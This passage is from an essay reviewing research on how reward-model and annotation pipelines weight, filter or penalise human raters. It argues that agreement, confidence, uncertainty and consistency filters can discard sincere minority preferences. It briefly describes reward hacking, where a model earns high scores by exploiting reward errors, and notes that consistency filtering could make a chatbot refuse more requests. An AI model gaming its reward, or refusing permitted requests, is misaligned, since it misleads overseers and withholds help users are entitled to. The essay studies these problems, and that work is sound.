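These scores would matter less if almost everyone agreed with the majority label. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, checked this for eight tasks: detecting hate speech, judging whether text is positive or negative, and identifying six emotions. They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

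Agreement was fairly uniform for joy, but for disgust 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative. A majority label can therefore poorly reflect what a third of the pool thinks. Some of these people may have been careless, and others probably scored low by chance. Annotators in the positive-or-negative task labelled only about 40 texts each, so chance alone would spread their scores by roughly 0.15.

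In that dataset, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, whose standard deviation was about 0.26, but a cut-off can still exclude a larger share of Black annotators. If the scores were normally distributed, removing everyone below 0.3 would exclude about 32% of White annotators and 40% of Black annotators.

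The people with the most at stake can be a small part of the annotator pool. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the group a statement targets may supply only a few of the annotators who judge whether it is offensive. If those few object and the majority does not, a score based on agreement with the majority would rate them as less reliable.

### Whom the filters remove

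To find out whether filters remove spammers or dissenters, researchers need data in which the spammers have been identified by other means. Such data are rare. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their 2025 spam study and could use only two. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 of them had been marked as spammers. These labels were based on several kinds of evidence, such as attention checks, but some may be wrong.

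The team scored everyone with MACE, CrowdTruth and average agreement with other annotators, then removed the lowest scorers one by one. At each step they counted how many people the filter had classified correctly. Removing nobody classifies 85% of people correctly on DICES-350 and 81% in the survey, because those are the shares of people who are genuine. A filter does better only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

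In the survey, at least half of the people each filter removed were genuine, no matter how many it removed. On DICES-350, MACE and average agreement did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody and reduced the variety of answers fastest.

Under every method, removing more people eventually moved the average answer away from that of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that it is safest to remove fewer than 5%. That limit is safe mainly because it removes so few people, at most 6 on DICES-350 and 10 in the survey, so even a perfect filter would leave most of the spammers in.

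#### Spammers who agree with everyone

The filters failed partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most real spammers gave answers as varied as anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to be less random than genuine annotators, repeating the same answer.

To test this, the team added artificial spammers. All three methods were good at detecting spammers who answered at random, but average agreement and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets to detect those who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE caught all of these on DICES-350 but failed in the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. The spammers there matched the inferred truth perfectly, so they appeared more competent than people who had read the questions.

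The problem may be smaller for comparisons between two replies. If the order is random, someone who always clicks the left-hand reply will match the majority only about half the time and so get a low agreement score. A sincere dissenter would still risk a low score, because she too can match the majority only half the time. Neither dataset contains comparisons of this kind, so the exact figures may not apply to reward models.

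Fleisig and colleagues recommend judging reliability by evidence other than the labels, such as how long people spend on a task or whether they pass test questions with known answers. Developers can also check whether people contradict themselves, a test that doesn't depend on anyone else's taste.

#### When dissent is a mistake

Some dissenters on DICES-350 had misunderstood the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted each annotator's labels with a short set of rules, such as marking a conversation unsafe if it contains misinformation and the chatbot changes the subject. They then looked for rules missing from a model of the experts' labels.

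Some annotators marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. Correcting these labels doesn't discount anyone's preferences. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle the matter, and Oesterling and colleagues think the annotators' objection was reasonable. An agreement score would penalise both groups in the same way, although the first group needs clearer instructions and the second disagrees with the experts about what is safe.

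*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confusion is widespread. It reviews 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025 and criticises researchers for treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose differences need cleaning away. The review identifies themes in the literature and does not measure how often filters remove sincere people, so the spam study is better evidence on that point. Recorded disagreement may also understate real disagreement, because the review reports that some workers hide their own views and guess what the client wants for fear of losing pay. Tying pay to an agreement score would give them another reason to do so.

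A "soft" version of Dawid–Skene keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing one. The review lists it among the methods that preserve a range of views, but the five-person example suggests that it often won't. The annotators split 4 to 1 on length, but the procedure gave odds of about 130,000 to 1 because its odds measure confidence in a single true answer, not how many people hold each view.

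### A separate truth for each group

This problem comes from assuming that each item has one true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) works like MACE but gives each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. It assumes that an annotator who isn't spamming gives her own group's label, so disagreeing with other groups doesn't lower her reliability score.

The NUTMEG experiments simulated 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Five annotators labelled each of 500 items, and the experiments varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators spammed. As disagreement increased, Dawid–Skene, MACE and majority voting became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them at every level of disagreement, without becoming less accurate for the majority. Its estimates of individual annotators' competence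 also correlated more strongly with their true competence (0.81) than MACE's did (0.58).

NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data on the minority. When five annotators are drawn at random for each item, about a third of items have no label from a group that makes up 20% of the pool. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and annotators spammed 10% of the time on average. The table gives the share of the minority's labels that NUTMEG recovered.

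| Annotators per item | Minority is 10% of pool | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Because the groups agreed on 80% of items, copying the majority's labels would have been right about 80% of the time. For a minority of 10%, NUTMEG exceeded that accuracy only with at least nine annotators per item. So a small group's own labels can be a worse guide to its views than the majority's labels, which is the usual argument for shrinkage. But copying the majority would give the wrong label for every item on which the groups disagree, and those are the items for which separate labels matter. Ivey and colleagues recommend collecting enough labels from each group, not just more labels overall.

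The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues divided annotators by age, gender, race or education and trained models to predict how each group would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than the alternatives for every division except race. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Many disagreements about offensiveness seemed to be personal, such as whether a compliment containing a swear word is offensive, and demographic groups did not capture them.

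NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as an input. Developers could infer groups from people's answers, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this. Either way, an atypical user gains little, because the model assumes that everyone in a group shares one true label. If she disagrees with her own group, NUTMEG treats her as a spammer, as MACE would. Some groups are also too small to model. In the tests on real data, Ivey and colleagues left out any group that had supplied 5% or less of the annotations.

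## Lower weight for contested and uncertain comparisons

A reliability score affects everything an annotator contributes. Some methods weight each comparison separately, so a person who usually agrees with the majority keeps full weight on most pairs and loses it only where she dissents. Others lower rewards that seem uncertain after training, when the system picks a response. Neither approach requires annotators' identities, so developers can use either one on datasets without worker IDs, but they can't easily check whose preferences they have discounted.

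### Choices the model did not expect

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed Adaptive-DPO, a method for training image generators on people's choices between pictures. It gives less weight to what they call "minority samples", which include both mistakes, such as choosing an obviously worse picture, and "valid but niche preferences". Their example of a niche preference is a choice between two pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat". The dataset records the right-hand picture as the winner, but when the team asked 25 people, 18 preferred the left. A preference shared by more than a quarter of those asked can therefore count as niche.

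The method uses no information about annotators. It checks each recorded choice against the model in training and smoothed copies of its earlier versions. Let c be the average probability that these versions give to the rejected picture, and let s be the variance of their predictions. The comparison's weight is

1/(1 + k·u), where u = s·c,

and k is 10 for the smaller of the two image generators in the tests.

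Suppose a developer applied this to the 80/20 example, and s was 0.5. While the model gives the short reply an 80% chance of winning, c is 0.8 for someone who chose the detailed reply and 0.2 for someone who chose the short one. Their comparisons get weights of 0.2 and 0.5. The weighted votes are now 40 to 4, which moves the model's prediction to 91%, raises c for the dissenters and lowers their weight again. If s stays at 0.5, the prediction settles at about 95%. Each dissenting comparison then counts for 0.17 and each of the others for 0.79, and the reward gap has grown from 1.39 to 2.90. (This leaves out a second term in the loss, which had little effect in the tests.)

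The discount lasts only while the model's predictions vary. If s fell to 0.01, a dissenting comparison with a c of 0.8 would keep 93% of its weight. The team expects obvious mistakes to have a large c and matters of taste to have a large s. Multiplying the two could therefore leave most of the weight on a mistake that consistently contradicts the model's predictions, while discounting a preference that is hard to learn.

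To test the method, the team reversed labels at random in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 959,000 choices between pictures. They scored the trained generators with ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people will like a picture. The smaller generator scored −0.15 before training.

| Labels reversed | Score with ordinary DPO | Score with Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
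| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO did better with 30% of the labels flipped than ordinary DPO did with none flipped. But this test, like others that flip labels, measures robustness to errors and provides no evidence about sincere dissent. The Adaptive-DPO paper points out that real minority samples differ from random ones.

The first row is more relevant because it uses people's real choices. The gain there could come from discounting mistakes, unusual tastes, or both. ImageReward can't separate these explanations because it gives each picture one score for everybody. A generator that stopped serving unusual tastes might well score higher.

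### Weighting by a small model's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replace most of the human choices altogether. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization, trains a small language model on a fraction of the human comparisons. The small model then labels the remaining pairs, and a larger model learns from those labels. Each pair gets a weight of

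2(σ(gap) − 0.5),

where the gap is the difference between the small model's scores for the two responses. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Suppose the small model learns from 30 of the 100 people in the running example, and these 30 also split four to one. It gives the short reply an 80% chance of winning, so it labels the short reply as preferred in all 70 remaining pairs, each with a weight of 0.6. The larger model is trained on no comparisons that favour detail. The weight reduces the influence of the majority's answer on a contested pair, but the minority's answer is still missing from the labels.

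The method works well by the usual measures. When the small model learned from 20% of a standard dataset, the larger model did better than one trained with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Training on only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident also beat training on the full set of human labels. Another reward model scored these tests, and each experiment ran once.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, also found that consistent data helps, although they looked at consistency between criteria rather than between people. Their data contain separate preferences for different aspects of quality, and these conflicted in nearly 30% of the examples in one dataset. They estimated how strongly the other aspects supported each recorded preference and kept the pairs with the most support. Training on just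 30% of the data, selected this way, could beat training on all of it.

They assume that these conflicts come mainly from poor data. Some probably do, but if one response is more accurate and the other is easier to follow, people with different priorities will sincerely choose differently. Dropping the pair removes evidence of what both groups prefer.

### Is a more divergent preference more likely to be noise?

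Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) is meant to help minorities. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used it to train separate reward models for seven countries in the PRISM data, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. They start from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. Let p be the probability that this model gives to a rater's choice. A filter keeps only the comparisons with p below a threshold, usually 0.5, so that training concentrates on what makes the country different. Each remaining comparison then gets a weight of

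min(p/(1 − p), 1)^(1/β),

where a larger β makes the weights more equal. At β = 1, a choice to which the global model gives a 40% chance has a weight of 0.67, and one to which it gives a 5% chance has a weight of 0.05. So the method first selects the comparisons on which a country differs and then gives the least weight to those on which it differs most. Efron and Morris's cap on shrinkage did the reverse, protecting people who were far from the average.

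Oh and colleagues justify this by arguing that a small divergence probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error. Whether that is true depends on how much tastes vary within the country. Suppose 10% of ratings are random clicks and the rest are sincere. The table compares a country where everyone shares the global taste with one where a fifth of people have the opposite taste, meaning they make a choice 95% of the time when the global model gives it a 5% probability.

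| Global model's probability for the choice | SCPO weight at β = 1 | Chance of a random click if everyone shares the global taste | Chance of a random click if a fifth have the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 12% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 22% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 53% | 19% |

The premise holds in the first country, which doesn't need its own reward model, because the most divergent choices there are more likely than not to be random clicks. It doesn't hold in the second country, where about four-fifths of the most divergent choices are sincere but still lose 95% of their weight.

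Oh and colleagues support the premise with selected examples. Some of the most extreme responses are plainly bad, such as one that breaks off into computer code. Other examples look like matters of taste. A Canadian rater asked whether Nietzsche was wrong, then gave 92 points out of 100 to a response that declined to judge and 52 to one that discussed the debate. A South African rater asked whether rich people control the government and preferred a response that called the topic complex over one that offered an opinion. Both comparisons got a weight of 0.25. Wanting an AI system not to take sides is a recognisable preference, and the Canadian rater's 40-point difference is unlikely to be a mistake.

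The team measured accuracy on all of a country's test comparisons and on those where that country's raters disagreed with the global model. These accuracies are averages over the seven countries for one of the two reward models the team tested.

| Training method | All comparisons | Comparisons that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
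| All of the country's data, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Weighting alone lowered average accuracy on both measures, and it lowered accuracy on the contradicting comparisons in all seven countries. Weighting combined with the filter did better than ordinary training on both measures. The filter removes comparisons that only repeat the global model's preferences, and the weights keep the remaining ones from dominating training. But the tuned version, which has the best overall accuracy, loses most of the improvement on the contradicting comparisons.

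Oh and colleagues don't regard that as a loss. They warn that high accuracy on those comparisons can mean a model is skewed towards biased opinions. Some of the comparisons must be errors, so perfect accuracy would be a bad sign, but the paper doesn't estimate how many errors there are. The best weighting also varied by country. New Zealand's model was most accurate at β = 4, the gentlest setting tested, which raises a weight from 0.25 to 0.71.

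### What contested judgements contribute

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested what happens when developers remove disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale. They then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers.

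| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 50% more than majority voting and six times as much as requiring full agreement. The comparison with full agreement is not quite fair, because raters differed at least slightly on about 85% of responses, which probably left only about 260 to learn from. But lack of data doesn't explain why majority voting did worse than averaging, since both produce one label per response. Unlike the majority rating, the average preserves some of what the outvoted rater thought.

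These results contradict the idea that contested data are mostly noise, but they don't show that dissenters got what they wanted. Men in the study rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so some raters may not have wanted the largest reduction in toxicity. How the team handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's changed toxicity by 0.084, while training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered it by 0.035.

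The results of the selection studies and of this experiment can both be correct, because split votes can come from noise or from real disagreement, and only noise is a good reason to give a comparison less weight.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied split votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sorted the causes into ten categories. Besides length and outright errors, the common ones were:

- formatting, a factor in 20% of split pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2
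- prompts with more than one reasonable reading (20% and 22%)
- taste in creative writing (14% and 22%)
- how much expertise a response assumes (10% in both)
- different ways of refusing a request (20% and 0%)

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. A system can ask what an ambiguous prompt means and learn which format a user likes. When people disagree about refusals, the developer may have to set a policy. Lowering the pair's weight does none of this, and it treats a dispute about formatting the same way as a factual error that some annotators missed.

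Sometimes the filtering happens before other developers see the data. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it gave the judgements on those pairs no weight, perhaps without knowing it.

#### Models are poor at spotting contested pairs

Confidence weighting relies on contested pairs having small reward gaps, but the Bradley–Terry models that Zhang and colleagues trained gave contested pairs about the same gaps as other pairs. When a strongly contested pair was compared with one on which annotators agreed, the contested pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. If small models like the one Afzali and colleagues used behave similarly, confidence weighting doesn't reliably lower the weight of contested pairs and often gives the majority's answer full weight.

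Reward models that also predict how much people will disagree did better, at 62% on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2. That is still too inaccurate for a filter meant to remove or protect only contested pairs.

Most of the evidence for filtering depends on automated judges, which have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. When annotators were divided over whether the model should have refused a request, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A training method that suppresses one side of such a disagreement can therefore win more often just because the judge favors the other.

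### Penalties on uncertain rewards

Even if every comparison counts equally in training, a system can discount some preferences when it uses the rewards. A common rule gives each response the score

mean − λ × standard deviation,

where λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose one reply has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. At λ = 1 their scores are 0.8 and 0.7, so the system picks the first, although its estimated reward is lower. The second would win at any λ below 0.83.

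To get the standard deviation, developers often train several copies of a reward model, or of its final layers, from different random starting points. These copies, called an ensemble, tend to agree on responses like those in the training data and differ on unfamiliar ones. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, treats the spread in their scores as epistemic uncertainty and uses it to set upper and lower bounds on each reward.

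#### The safety reason

Developers use these penalties mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing what people want. Picking the top-scoring reply makes the problem worse because it favors replies whose scores are too high. Suppose a system generates 100 replies of equal true value, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.8. The top-scoring reply will on average score 2.0 units above its true value. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap would be only 0.5. A system that chooses among both kinds of reply and ignores uncertainty will mostly pick those with the least certain scores.

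Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found experimental support for caution in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They used a reward model to pick the best of several responses to each of 500 prompts. A stronger reward model judged the picks to be better when the system penalised responses with a large estimated spread.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tested a different penalty on agents moving around a grid, where trap squares gave a reward that did not reflect the real goal. On the largest grid, the penalty cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard method.

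#### Who loses when the penalty is for lack of data

A penalty for lack of data falls on responses that few people have rated. Suppose two responses each have an average rating of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 between people. A hundred people have rated the first and four have rated the second, so the standard errors of the averages are 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting λ standard errors, with λ = 1, gives scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The second response would need an average rating above 1.4 to win. If the four are low-activity users whose tastes few others share, they lose their favourite response because they have provided so little data, much as shrinkage would replace their preferences with other people's.

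This loss is temporary if the system collects more ratings. After 100 people have rated the second reply, it also scores 0.9. But if the system collects ratings only on the replies it shows, the second reply may never get more, because the penalty keeps it from appearing. *RewardUQ* lists research that uses uncertainty in the opposite way, to decide which comparisons to ask people for or to give uncertain replies a bonus. A developer could combine the two and penalize uncertain replies when choosing what to show users, while asking volunteers to rate the replies that the penalty excludes.

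### Penalties for disagreement

More data does not remove a penalty for disagreement, because the penalty depends on how much people differ from each other. The table shows three replies that the 80 people in the majority value differently from the 20 in the minority.

| Reply | Value to each of the 80 | Value to each of the 20 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
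| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

With no penalty, the system picks B. At λ = 1 it picks A, although B is just as good for the 80 and much better for the 20. The safety argument doesn't apply here, since this happens even if all these values are known exactly. If the penalty were for lack of data instead, the system would pick B after about five ratings.

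The penalty is easier to defend when the choice is between A and C. The majority prefers C, but C harms the 20, and the penalty protects them. A standard deviation can't distinguish B from C because it doesn't show whether a minority loves a reply or hates it.

A low percentile can distinguish B from C. If people's values were normally distributed, the mean minus one standard deviation would be the 16th percentile, the value that 84% of people exceed. The mean minus one standard deviation is 0.4 for B, but nobody values B below 1. The actual 16th percentile is 1 for B and −1 for C. A developer who wants to protect people from bad replies should therefore estimate how bad a reply is for those who like it least, instead of penalising spread in both directions.

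#### Methods that combine the two

Singha's formula penalises both kinds of uncertainty at once. An action's score is

mean/(1 + λ(α·σₘ + β·σₕ)),

where σₘ is the disagreement between copies of the model, σₕ is the disagreement between annotators, and α and β set how much each matters. If α and β are equal, an action on which there is no data and one on which people sincerely differ can get exactly the same discount.

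The formula assumes that the reward's possible error grows with both kinds of uncertainty. That is plausible when data is lacking, but when people have different tastes, the average can be accurate even if they differ widely. Singha's experiments don't test this, because the feedback comes from three synthetic annotators. Dividing also has the odd effect of raising the scores of harmful actions when their rewards are uncertain. With λ, α and β all at 1, an action with a mean of −2 and a total uncertainty of 1 scores −1, which is better than an action known to have a reward of −1.5.

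Fang and colleagues try to measure disagreement separately. Their model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and predicts that people prefer a to b with probability

Φ((r(a) − r(b))/√(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so strong preferences with wide disagreement look the same as weak preferences with little. Doubling everything wouldn't change which response has the best penalised score. But in practice, when the team trained the model on comparisons alone, r and s were strongly correlated, which suggests that it had not separated quality from disagreement.

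They add labels that place each response above or below two quality thresholds. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. Adding the labels weakened the correlation and improved accuracy. However, the labels came from another reward model or a language model, not from the annotators, so they reflect one automated estimate of quality and don't show which people disagree or why.

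### Measuring the cost to particular groups

The main results for these penalties are averages. *RewardUQ* evaluates accuracy and calibration over whole test sets, Fang and colleagues report the average score from a single judge, and Singha counts visits to traps. None of these measures shows whether responses got worse for users who supplied little data or have contested preferences. The SCPO experiments come closer because they report accuracy by country, but they concern weights in training and treat everyone in a country as one group.

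A developer with annotator IDs could test whether the penalty gives some groups responses they like less by picking responses with λ at 0 and at 1, then asking people in each group to compare the two picks. The developer would need to measure the safety benefit separately, for example by counting how often each pick contains a serious error. If the penalty prevented few errors and a low-activity group consistently preferred the picks made without it, the penalty would discount that group's preferences for little gain in safety.

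## Discounting people who contradict themselves

Self-contradiction is the most defensible reason to discount anyone, because a consistency score, unlike an agreement-based score, doesn't penalise people for differing from others. If a person picks one reply today and the other tomorrow, and nothing has changed, she may have no preference between them, so ignoring her click may not discard a real preference.

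Keeping random clicks does limited harm because they don't favour either side. Adding 50 people who answer at random to the 80/20 example gives about 105 votes for the short reply and 45 for the detailed one. The reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85, but the short reply still wins. But removing sincere people by mistake can change the winner. The case for discounting therefore depends on how well inconsistency identifies people who have no preference.

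### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea that people answer questions on which they have no view comes from survey research. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people changed their answers so often that many seemed to be responding at random. Converse later called such answers "non-attitudes".

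The simplest version of the theory divides people into those with a fixed view and those who answer at random. Anyone who changes sides between the first two interviews must be in the random group, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. The data fitted this prediction almost perfectly on one question, about power and housing.

People who have real preferences but express them unreliably can also produce this pattern. The table compares two imaginary populations answering a two-option question.

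| Pattern of answers | 51% answer at random, 49% never change | Everyone picks their favourite 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers differ | 26% | 26% |
| Three answers are not all the same | 38% | 38% |
| Four answers split evenly | 19% | 10% |

If the two options are equally popular, distinguishing these populations takes at least four answers per person. Half the first population has no preference to discount, while everyone in the second has one. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the same interviews and rejected Converse's thesis, partly because people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude.

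Another possibility is that people often construct a preference while answering, as Slovic (1995) describes in *The construction of preference*. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which equivalent ways of asking produce different orderings. For example, someone may choose A over B but score B higher. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on how people are asked.

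A person's constructed preferences still contain some information about what she wants. She might like a neutral answer when she is thinking about balance and dislike it when she is thinking about evasiveness, and both considerations matter to her.

### Contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of answer in two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people rated chatbot responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

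Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The share rose to 54.9% in a wider pool of PRISM pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one compares.

The PluriHarms figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases people rated the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers expected. The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence, and for these, 29% of the paired ratings differed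 by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

PRISM examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
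| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the response | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

The researchers used judgement to sort the cases, relying partly on the topic. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 cases involving generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They did the same with seven of the eight cases involving facts, but with none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks. The strongest reason for ignoring an answer therefore applies mainly to greetings and plain facts, where a minority has little to lose. It doesn't justify giving less weight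 to someone's political ratings because she was careless when rating replies to a greeting.

The 44 cases also can't show how common contradiction is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In some cases, the person may have given both scores at the same time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses sampled from the same model. If the responses were identical, a participant would have scored the same text twice on one screen, perhaps thinking that she had to pick a winner. This probably explains some of the cases, since it seems unlikely that anyone would type "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person" in two separate conversations.

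### Which views a consistency filter removes

To score each PluriHarms rater, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random set of her ratings.

People with higher ratios rated content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the pool's average by about 6.6 points.

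The team then simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 (7.3%) when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority labels, which appears to be the sum of the two results.

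Even at the lower figure, the filter shifts the average towards judging content harmful, and a chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests. None of the 14 traits the team tested, including race, gender, age, education and political views, clearly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer who compared the pool's demographics before and after filtering might find nothing wrong.

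Discounting inconsistent raters would mainly reduce the weight of permissive ones. If consistency and strictness are both normally distributed, dropping the less consistent half of raters would remove about 87% of the most permissive fifth and only 13% of the strictest fifth. Demographic quotas would do little to restore the permissive view. Li and colleagues found that PluriHarms raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm ratings, but demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation.

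The ratio is also a poor measure of self-contradiction, because it compares ratings of different prompts. The PluriHarms prompts range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Suppose one person rates five prompts in a theme 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 900, their ratios are 0.07 and 1.11. Both rank the prompts in the same order and neither has contradicted herself, but the second looks far less consistent because she finds the milder prompts acceptable. This may partly explain the correlation with permissiveness.

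### Whether inconsistent people have preferences

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people with real preferences will sometimes contradict themselves. Someone with a reward gap of 1 between two replies picks her favourite 73% of the time, so if asked twice, she will give different answers 39% of the time. With a gap of 3, her answers will differ only 9% of the time. A consistency score therefore favours people with strong preferences over people with mild ones.

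People can answer some questions less consistently than others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on controversial choices. In the larger of the paper's two studies, they changed their answers 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial choices. An annotator who is given more controversial choices will therefore look less reliable.

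*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, found that participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers used each person's other choices to estimate how close a decision was for them. Answers were less stable when the decision was closer and when the person took more factors into account. The most consistent participants relied more and more on their most important factor as the sessions went on. The researchers could not tell whether these people had clarified their views or were tired, so a filter that discounts inconsistent people could favour those who have stopped weighing the alternatives.

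People's judgements of chatbot responses are similarly unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 59% for comparisons they had first marked "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on "much better" comparisons. This makes the test less noisy, but a model can pass it while ignoring every mild preference.

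People may also have lasting preferences that individual ratings capture poorly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when the same people both rated and ranked four conversations in one sitting, the two methods produced the same favourite only 69% of the time.

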